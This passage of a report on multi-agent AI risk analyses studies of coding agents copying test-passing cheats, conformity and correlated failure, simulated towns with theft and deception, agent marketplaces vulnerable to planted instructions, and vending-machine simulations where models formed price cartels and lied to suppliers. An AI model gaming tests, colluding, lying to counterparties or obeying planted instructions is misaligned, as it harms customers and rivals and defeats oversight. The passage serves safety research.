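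Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So part of what looked like a group effect came from the instructions, and a test of a single agent could have found the instructions' effect.

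The rest did depend on other agents. In a later experiment with the same model, putting one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying to 68%, so most agents still copied a cheat that had worked, even after learning that it was no longer accepted.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no code was labelled as accepted. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

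The planted cheater had only six neighbours in a network with 191 live agents, so most of the first 11% must have started cheating for some other reason. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. This suggests that agents can push one another towards cheating even when nobody sets a bad example.

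Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when agents stayed in the same conversation. Agents that stayed after seeing a cheat accepted cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the big networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. This suggests that starting each job with a fresh agent and an empty record is an easy precaution.

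There are three reasons not to apply these percentages to deployed teams. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages measure how cheating spreads, not how often it starts. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

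The design of the experiments also weakens premise 2 a little. In many of them, Vaid showed an agent a record prepared in advance, with no live teammates. A developer could do the same in an ordinary test of one agent. So single-agent tests miss these harms mainly because they leave out other agents' work. Testers could include that work, but they would have to guess which kinds to include.

### Why agreement can be empty

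If 50 agents all recommend the same caterer, their agreement may be no evidence at all, though the manager might take it as strong evidence. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of up to 1,000 agents a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random choice. Then, one at a time, agents saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that their prompts never told them to agree or to follow the majority.

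Most models followed it anyway, and in a regular way. Let *m* be the lead of one option as a share of the group. If 50 agents split 30 to 20, *m* is 10/50, or 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the leading option is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If *β* is 0, the agent picks at random. If *β* is 3.75, a value that reproduces how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed, an agent that sees a 30–20 split picks the leader about 82% of the time.

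On average, repeated updating moves the lead from *m* towards tanh(*βm*). When *β* is below 1, tanh(*βm*) is smaller than *m*, so any lead shrinks and the group never settles. When *β* is above 1, a small lead grows. Complete agreement requires a larger *β*, roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

For most models, the pull toward the majority weakened as groups grew, so groups could agree only up to a certain size. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are all old, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so current models can probably agree in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for the limit: models have trouble detecting a narrow lead in a long list of opinions. They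 can detect a wide lead, so a group's large size offers little protection against consensus once most members already agree.

In the caterer example, suppose the two firms are equally good and the agents can see each other's votes. Chance might produce a 27–23 split, and the minority could then switch to match the majority, making it 50–0. The manager would do better to collect every vote before showing any of them.

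In Öz's article, De Marzo warns that individually aligned agents can become "collectively misaligned" through conformity alone. The *Science Advances* experiment couldn't test that, because neither option was wrong. De Marzo also cautions that the experiment shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a related experiment that comes closer to a harm. Agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on the same name from a list of ten. Groups of 24 reached a shared convention within about 15 rounds with every model but the weakest. According to *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's), the groups also developed biases that the researchers couldn't trace to any individual agent. If that is right, testing each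 agent alone would have missed these biases.

### Five checkers or five copies

Agents can fail together without communicating. If they share a model, instructions or data, they may make the same error at the same time. *Multi-Agent Risks* calls this correlated failure and predicts that it will matter more if a few models power most agents.

Suppose the manager has five agents check every contract, and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the agents are copies that all miss the same 10%, an error gets past all five one time in ten, and the last four agents add nothing. Testing each agent alone would give the same score in both cases.

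Real copies should fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared blind spot does most of the damage. Suppose 1% of errors are invisible to every copy, and each copy independently misses about 9.1% of the others, which again makes 10% overall. Then:

| Checkers | Errors missed if fully independent | Errors missed with a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
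| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |

With the blind spot, five checkers miss about 1,000 times as many errors as they would if they failed independently. The second checker is well worth having and the third helps a bit, but the fourth and fifth are almost useless. The manager should spend the money for those two on a different kind of check, such as a simple program that compares the contract's price with the budget.

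Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies behave alike. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents had to build something impressive, and over half built ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers. Those with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models. A principal would need to know how often copies miss the same error, but Anthropic gives no figure for this. Using models from several companies should help, but their training data overlap, so their errors may overlap too.

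### Simulated towns

The most widely reported evidence comes from a simulation in which Akkil, Kokku and colleagues put ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days and left them to govern it (*Emergence World*, 2026). The agents had more than 120 tools, could pass laws by vote, and had to earn enough energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines the paper's figures with crime counts from the developer Emergence AI's project web page, also titled *Emergence World*.

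| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 12 |

The Claude town looks safe in every column but the last. Its agents told others they had no credits left and asked for help, when the ledger showed they still had some.

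Desmarais (2026) accurately reported for Euronews that agents without human oversight had descended into theft, death and the collapse of whole societies. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied the published logs in *Guardrails Between Agents* and concluded that the agents appeared to have died because they ran out of energy, though the Euronews report could easily leave the impression that they killed one another. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and were all dead within a week. The rules were also not enforced, since an agent could report a crime at the police station but nothing would happen.

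Hyland-Wood and colleagues then built their own version of the town and ran it many times with Grok agents. In three runs with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. Akkil and colleagues give figures from one run per town, so their exact counts deserve little weight, although they report that the broad pattern held when they repeated the runs.

In the second study in the rebuilt town, one agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile, taken from the original project, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The study is a poor example of safe agents making an unsafe group, because one agent was unsafe by design. The researchers had also tuned the town beforehand to produce at least ten crimes a day.

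When software blocked every attempted crime, agents committed none in any run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the protocol they were testing, but the result is hardly surprising, since an agent can't use a tool that the software blocks. It counts against relying too much on premise 3, because if someone can list a harmful action in advance, a program can block it without anyone watching.

The mixed town bears more directly on premise 2 because it shows how the same models behave alongside other models. Emergence AI stresses on its web page that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft there. The paper reports three violations by these agents in 8,168 actions. The Grok agents' behaviour changed far more, and for the better. Their violations fell from 4.6% of actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. If the other models caused these changes, they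 mostly improved behaviour, but one run with a few agents per model may be too little evidence to show that they had any effect.

Simulations like these can show that a kind of failure is possible, and repeated runs can identify its causes. They can't measure how often it happens in real companies, where agents have different tools, tasks and incentives. Akkil and colleagues also didn't run a town with human supervisors for comparison, so their results can't establish that supervision would have helped.

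Some evidence now comes from outside simulations. Anderson uses three recent incidents to argue that safe behaviour in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups. In one, according to METR, agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 OpenAI agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents were chosen because they went badly, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them either, but they make it hard to dismiss premise 2 as a product of artificial experiments.

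### When a team does better

Even if Premise 2 is true, a team could still be safer than a single agent if its members catch more errors than they cause. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, the best team result was 80.8% better, on financial analysis, and the worst was 70% worse, on a planning game.

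Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can do separately, with a coordinator to combine them. In the planning game, each step depends on earlier ones, and every kind of team did at least 39% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still took effort. Models have improved a lot since then, so a single agent can probably pass that 45% mark on many more tasks today. The pattern is loose, though, as the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

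A coordinator that checks the agents' work seems to stop many mistakes from reaching the final result. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' steps that teams whose members worked independently multiplied errors by 17.2, while teams in which a coordinator checked the work before combining it still multiplied them by 4.4. The higher figure doesn't mean that the final answers were wrong 17 times as often.

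In a more recent success, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, share a forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decisions. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This overstates the team's advantage, because it used about four times as much computing and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to look in the core code. There, both methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. Still, only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would find more than using either alone. In this task, an agent that missed a flaw also didn't spoil another's work. When Anthropic asked similar groups to build a game together, where the parts did depend on each other, the games were consistently bad.

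*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on whoever proposes a multi-agent design. That seems a reasonable default for the manager too, unless her job splits cleanly into separate parts.

In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the workers. So copies of a model don't always share a blind spot, perhaps because a reviewer has no test of its own to pass. But 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated as well. Rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from learning from them. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

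Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels on the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 when they got one, and 2 when they got two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

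The manager's booking is closer to the planning game than to the search for security flaws, because the menu depends on the diets, the price depends on the menu, and the deposit depends on the contract. She would probably do better with one agent that has the whole brief, plus a separate checker that reads the contract and the original list of diets before any money is paid.

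## Agents that compete: markets, bargaining and pricing

The caterer may have its own agent working on its behalf. Careful handoffs can't resolve this conflict of interest, even if the manager uses only one agent and a good checker. An error within a team usually hurts everyone, but in a market, if her agent overpays by $500, the caterer gains $500. The caterer therefore has a reason to find out what led to the mistake and make it happen again.

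This makes a clean record less reassuring, because future bookings may not resemble past ones. Suppose her agent has made 300 good bookings but would accept any price that came with a countdown timer. No caterer has tried a timer yet. Once one does and it works, others will copy it. The error rate could then jump from under 1% to whatever share of caterers use timers, even though her agent hasn't changed.

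### A simulated marketplace

To study such problems, Microsoft researchers built a market in which 100 agents acted for fictional customers and 300 acted for fictional businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

The agents could take five actions, all without human approval. A customer's agent could search for businesses, and either side could send text messages and check for new ones. A business's agent could send an order proposal with items and prices, and the customer's agent could accept it by sending a payment.

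Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as parking, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worthless. Bansal and colleagues measured the customer's utility in dollars as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the whole need met, *F* (for fit) is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items.

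One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the plate costs $10.99 on average, *V* is $21.98. If the agent pays $10.99 at a restaurant with both amenities, the customer gains $21.98 − $10.99 = $10.99. If it pays $9.50 at another suitable restaurant, the customer gains $12.48. But if the $9.50 restaurant has no live music, *F* is 0 and the customer is $9.50 worse off than if the agent had bought nothing.

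The agent should therefore ask before it pays. If the $10.99 restaurant definitely fits, the $9.50 one is a better choice only when the agent is more than 93% sure about the music. A person might not bother to phone two restaurants to save $1.49, but an agent can message both at almost no cost.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules:

- pick at random among businesses with the right menu
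- pick the cheapest business with the right menu
- pick at random among businesses with the right menu and amenities
- pick the cheapest business with the right menu and amenities, which is the best possible result

When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three best matches, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten businesses, they did worse, though the leading companies' models still beat both rules that ignored amenities. So the agents were good at questioning a few suitable sellers and choosing between them, but much worse at finding those sellers.

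### More options, worse choices

In another test, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100. Total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's blog post, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that utility with Sonnet 4 fell from roughly 1,800 to 600, or from $18 to $6 per customer. The extra results should have helped, or at least done no harm, since an agent can ignore them.

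Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, and Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged over a hundred businesses but did worse than when it could see only three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context and increase the chance that a poor offer arrives early.

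A poor early offer could do a lot of harm because the agents rarely waited for another. They chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replied first. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the published rates are multiples of one in fifteen, so each model may have made as few as 15 purchases per test. But every model that bought anything showed the bias.

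Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible, and the customer loses nothing if the offers are identical. But it encourages sellers to invest in speed over quality. Suppose a caterer can spend $5,000 on either better ingredients or a system that answers every enquiry within a tenth of a second. If customers' agents nearly always take the first offer, the caterer should buy the system.

### Sellers that lie

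Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. They tried fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and weaker and stronger versions of planted instructions (text written to look like a command to the customer's agent).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did far worse, and planted instructions could divert all their payments to the manipulator. Fake awards and reviews also led the two small models to pay manipulators more.

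Yet Sonnet 4.5, the model that resisted lies best, accepted the first offer every time in some of the tests. A caterer who knew this could get the job by replying first, without making up an award. So a buyer shouldn't take a good score against manipulation as evidence that an agent is hard to exploit.

From these results, Bansal and colleagues argue that people should keep control of high-stakes purchases, with agents assisting them and gaining more autonomy as they prove trustworthy. They note that the customers' losses came from the agents' mistakes, not from conflicting incentives, since each agent's goal was to serve its customer. If so, a customer who checks the purchase shares the agent's goal and may catch what it missed.

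That is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no version of the market included a person. Whether oversight helps also depends on what the person sees. A manager who approves one finished offer can notice that the vegetarian menu is missing, but not that a better caterer replied two seconds later. To see that, she would need the agent to collect several offers and show them side by side.

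### Stronger and weaker bargainers

The models in that market are now badly dated, and the search problems and first-offer bias may have shrunk. The newer experiments mostly study bargaining rather than search, so they don't establish whether they have, but they do show what happens when one side has a better agent.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then bargained in the company's chat system without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

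Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, each participant was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

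The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

This is a problem for the claim that people can notice harms that automatic checks miss. Someone who sees that her bicycle sold for $38 can't tell that a better agent would have got $65. In the review rule, *q* is close to zero for this kind of error, so it is rarely worth having her review the sale. A program that compared the price with those of similar bicycles would do better.

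The gap may be smaller for ordinary shopping. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers in deals between two strong agents. The gaps differ possibly because a broken bicycle has no standard price, which leaves more to bargain over. On a $10,000 catering contract, a 2% gap costs the manager $200 and a 12% gap $1,200.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on business contracts. It covers 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who had private information about demand bargained with a seller who didn't, over how much to supply and for what total payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the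 middle group and none for the companies' best models.

Within one company's range, the better model won a larger share of the gains. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But between companies, the maker of the model predicted the split better than the model's capability did. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. A manager who picks an agent by its general test scores could therefore end up with a poor bargainer.

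A user's instructions to an agent may matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay was, and this stated cost accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were split. Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once it adjusted for sellers' higher asking prices. My best guess is that an agent can use a cost of delay in its calculations but not an instruction about tone, though neither experiment tested this directly.

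### When knowing more doesn't help

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that the side with private information usually got the smaller share. A person selling a used car would normally profit from being the only one who knew its faults. With Opus 4.7, the seller finished 0.41 behind the buyer on a normalised scale when only the seller had the information, and 0.29 ahead when only the buyer had it.

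*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The agents it studied worked out the other side's priorities fairly well, then made concessions without getting anything of equal value in return. So when the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer benefited more than the seller did. If the manager's agent behaves this way, telling it more about the caterer could raise her bill.

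Agents can exploit an information gap in other settings, however. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where the seller, like a mechanic, often knows better than the customer what the customer needs. When GPT-5.1 agents acted as self-interested sellers for 16 rounds, the sellers profited, and the customers' agents kept buying even though this left customers with well under the $102 they would have had by staying out of the market. The sellers' instructions made a large difference here too. Sellers told to dislike unequal outcomes were much less likely to provide less than the customer needed.

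### High prices without an agreement

Customers can also lose when sellers' agents stop competing. Firms that agree to fix prices break the law in many countries. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

Suppose two caterers each earn $100 a week when both charge a high price and $60 when both compete. A caterer that undercuts the other earns $150 for one week, after which both compete for good. Let *δ* be how much a caterer values a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth 100/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 150 + 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*). High prices pay better when

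100 > 150(1 − *δ*) + 60*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* > 5/9, or about 0.56.

Almost any business values a dollar received next week at more than 56 cents today. If its agent can respond to a price cut within a minute, a rival that undercuts it profits for even less time, and high prices become easier to sustain.

Agents don't need to do this calculation to end up with high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language model agents set prices against each other over many rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result, in which agents with a lasting memory divided a market between them by specialising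 in different products, again without talking to each other.

There is a good argument that collusion will be harder in real markets than in experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, and argues that differences between agents make high prices harder to sustain. In the caterer example, an agent with a *δ* of 0.4 will undercut, and the other agent gains nothing by holding its price. Collusion is also harder when agents can't see each other's prices, since a seller can't respond to a price cut it doesn't know about. But if most caterers buy the same booking software with the same default instructions, their agents may be nearly as alike as those in the experiments.

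### Vending machines and price cartels

Agents that can talk to their rivals sometimes propose a cartel outright. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. In *Vending-Bench 2*, it tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

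*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Such agreements are tempting to break. If three machines split the sales equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the bottles sold. If one machine charges $2.14 and every customer goes there, it earns 64 cents on every bottle sold, or nearly three times as much in total, until the others respond. Opus matched the $2.14 price, and Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

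Management, nominally the overseer, answered every message with the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* suggests that an agent with a hard target and nobody responding to its reports may learn that ethical limits don't affect the outcome. It also reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards it. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

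Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three new models. The table shows this alongside the earlier results for Anthropic's models, which come partly from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

| Report, 2026 | Model | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models |
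| June | Claude Fable 5 | The only one of three models to start a cartel in the Arena; formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs found that all three September models lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

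These are simulations with a handful of games per model and instructions that reward only money. A company that told its agent to obey competition law might see less of this. But Opus 5's behaviour suggests that an agent can recognise the law and still not follow it, so the instruction alone would be a weak safeguard.

### Would better models remove these faults?

These faults may come from immature models and disappear as models improve, even if no one approves purchases. This argument is largely convincing for mistakes that hurt the agent's own principal. The best models Liang and Xu tested accepted no loss-making contracts, and the better models in Microsoft's market mostly ignored fake awards. Developers also have a strong incentive to keep reducing such mistakes, because their customers bear the losses.

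Better models don't automatically fix unequal bargaining, because the inequality depends on the difference between the two agents. If the manager and every caterer upgrade their models, she may be no better off. She would lose only if she fell behind, but the experience of Project Deal participants suggests that she might not realise it.

The reply is weakest for collusion and lying to suppliers, which can make money for the agent's principal at someone else's expense. A more capable agent that serves its principal more faithfully could well be better at both. Andon Labs' results don't show steady progress. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, two later Claude models colluded freely, and Opus 5.5 did not collude. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

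Some evidence suggests that good behaviour doesn't have to reduce profits much. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests and had the highest average balance, $15,515. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 ($9,235 against $11,182), but those figures come from games without rivals, so its refusal to join cartels can't explain the difference. If honest agents can also be the most profitable, developers can train for both. Buyers would still need someone to test each new version, because the last version's behaviour was a poor guide to the next one's.

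### Would better market rules?

The other reply is that markets can be designed so that these faults don't matter. The platform could easily fix first-offer bias, for example, by holding all offers until noon and then showing them to the customer's agent together, in random order. A caterer would then gain nothing by replying within a tenth of a second, and nobody would have to approve the purchase. The platform could also show three good matches instead of a hundred, and a signed mandate could cap what the agent may pay.

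Rules can also remove the reward for lying. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if no participant can do better by misreporting what it wants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules like those that assign students to schools, and found that strategy-proof ones work even better with agents than with people. Under the Boston mechanism, which rewards tactical answers, the agents misreported their preferences extensively. With some models, though, a strategy-proof rule didn't produce more honesty than one that wasn't strategy-proof.

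Suppose three caterers could provide the manager's lunch at costs of $4,000, $4,600 and $5,200. Each submits one sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins, but she pays it the amount of the second-lowest bid. If they all bid their true costs, the first caterer wins and receives $4,600. It can't get more by bidding higher, because its bid affects only whether it wins. Bargaining skill no longer matters, so a weak agent can run this auction as well as a strong one.

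This works much less well against a cartel. Suppose the caterers' agents agree that the first will bid $4,000 and the others $8,000. The first caterer wins and collects $8,000. In the vending-machine game, any member could gain by undercutting the agreed price by a cent. Here, a rival would have to bid below $4,000 to win, and would then receive only $4,000 for a lunch that costs it at least $4,600. A rule that makes individual lies pointless can therefore make an agreement among the bidders more stable. She could limit the overpayment by refusing to pay more than, say, $5,500, but she would need a decent estimate of the caterers' costs to choose that figure.

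Market rules also depend on who writes them. The perfect search in Microsoft's experiment always returned the best matches for the customer, while a real platform may prefer to return the businesses that pay it most. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and customers lose out even though the platforms and sellers never made an agreement. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier purchases is a more promising rule. It made the expert sellers in the information-gap study more honest, but dishonesty stayed high.

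So good rules can replace approval for many ordinary purchases, but they do little about cartels and self-interested platforms. Approval by the buyer wouldn't help much with those either. The manager would see three sealed bids, check that her agent had chosen the lowest, and approve an $8,000 lunch without knowing that the bids were rigged. Andon Labs could identify the vending-machine cartels because it could read every model's emails and reasoning. If the caterers had kept the same records, a competition authority could demand them.

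## How one agent manipulates another

One agent manipulates another when it steers the other's choice by deception, pressure or planted instructions instead of by true and relevant information. A cartel can overcharge the manager even if her agent makes no mistakes, but a caterer can also profit by causing her agent to make one, for example with a false claim or a command hidden in a menu.

Researchers draw the boundaries of manipulation slightly differently. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines it as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision, and treats coercion separately. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides influence into persuasion, deception and coercion. The distinction matters little to the manager, since a threat and a lie can both make her agent act against her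 interests.

### Where persuasion ends

The caterer's agent is persuading honestly when it points out that its kitchen is two streets from the venue. A useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the buyer's agent knew everything the seller's agent knows. The short distance would still count in the caterer's favour, but an invented award would not.

Real urgency passes this test, and a fake countdown fails it. If another customer wants the same date and the caterer will decide at five o'clock, her agent should know that. A caterer that really withdraws every offer after ten minutes, purely to stop customers comparing prices, falls in between. This is hard bargaining if the caterer presents the deadline as its own policy, but manipulation if it blames high demand.

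Whether a true but selective sales pitch misleads a buyer depends on what the buyer infers from the omission. Buyers don't expect a caterer to mention that a rival is cheaper. But if the manager's agent has listed a nut allergy and the caterer's agent praises the menu without mentioning that it contains nuts, the manager's agent will probably conclude that the food is safe. Zaman and colleagues ran a similar test in which a scripted buyer asked AI sellers five factual questions, and they graded each answer as accurate, misleading or false. Product quality affected the rate of bad answers over three times as much as the seller's instructions or rewards did.

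Bluffing is harder to classify. A caterer that calls $4,500 its final price when it would take $4,200 has said something false, but experienced bargainers expect this and discount it. Zaman and colleagues apply a stricter standard in their bargaining game, where two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, and overstating the value by more than 10% counts as manipulation. If both agents value the tokens at 50 and report honestly, each gets 50 tokens, but if one claims 150 instead, it gets 75. Inventing a competitor's price, as Opus 5.5 did with its suppliers, is a clearer case of manipulation because the other side has more reason to rely on the claim.

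Threats need a different test, because they can work even on an agent that fully understands them. A caterer can legitimately threaten to walk away, since it has no obligation to provide lunch, but it is manipulating the manager if it threatens to send other caterers false complaints about them.

Accidental misinformation can do as much harm as a lie. A caterer who accidentally sends an out-of-date allergen sheet will presumably correct it when someone points out the mistake, whereas a manipulator will look for another lie. It is often difficult to tell an accident from a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked agents afterwards whether they had said anything they believed to be false, the share of false claims they admitted ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

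### Orders hidden in information

A language model receives its principal's instructions, other agents' messages and the web pages it reads as a single stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

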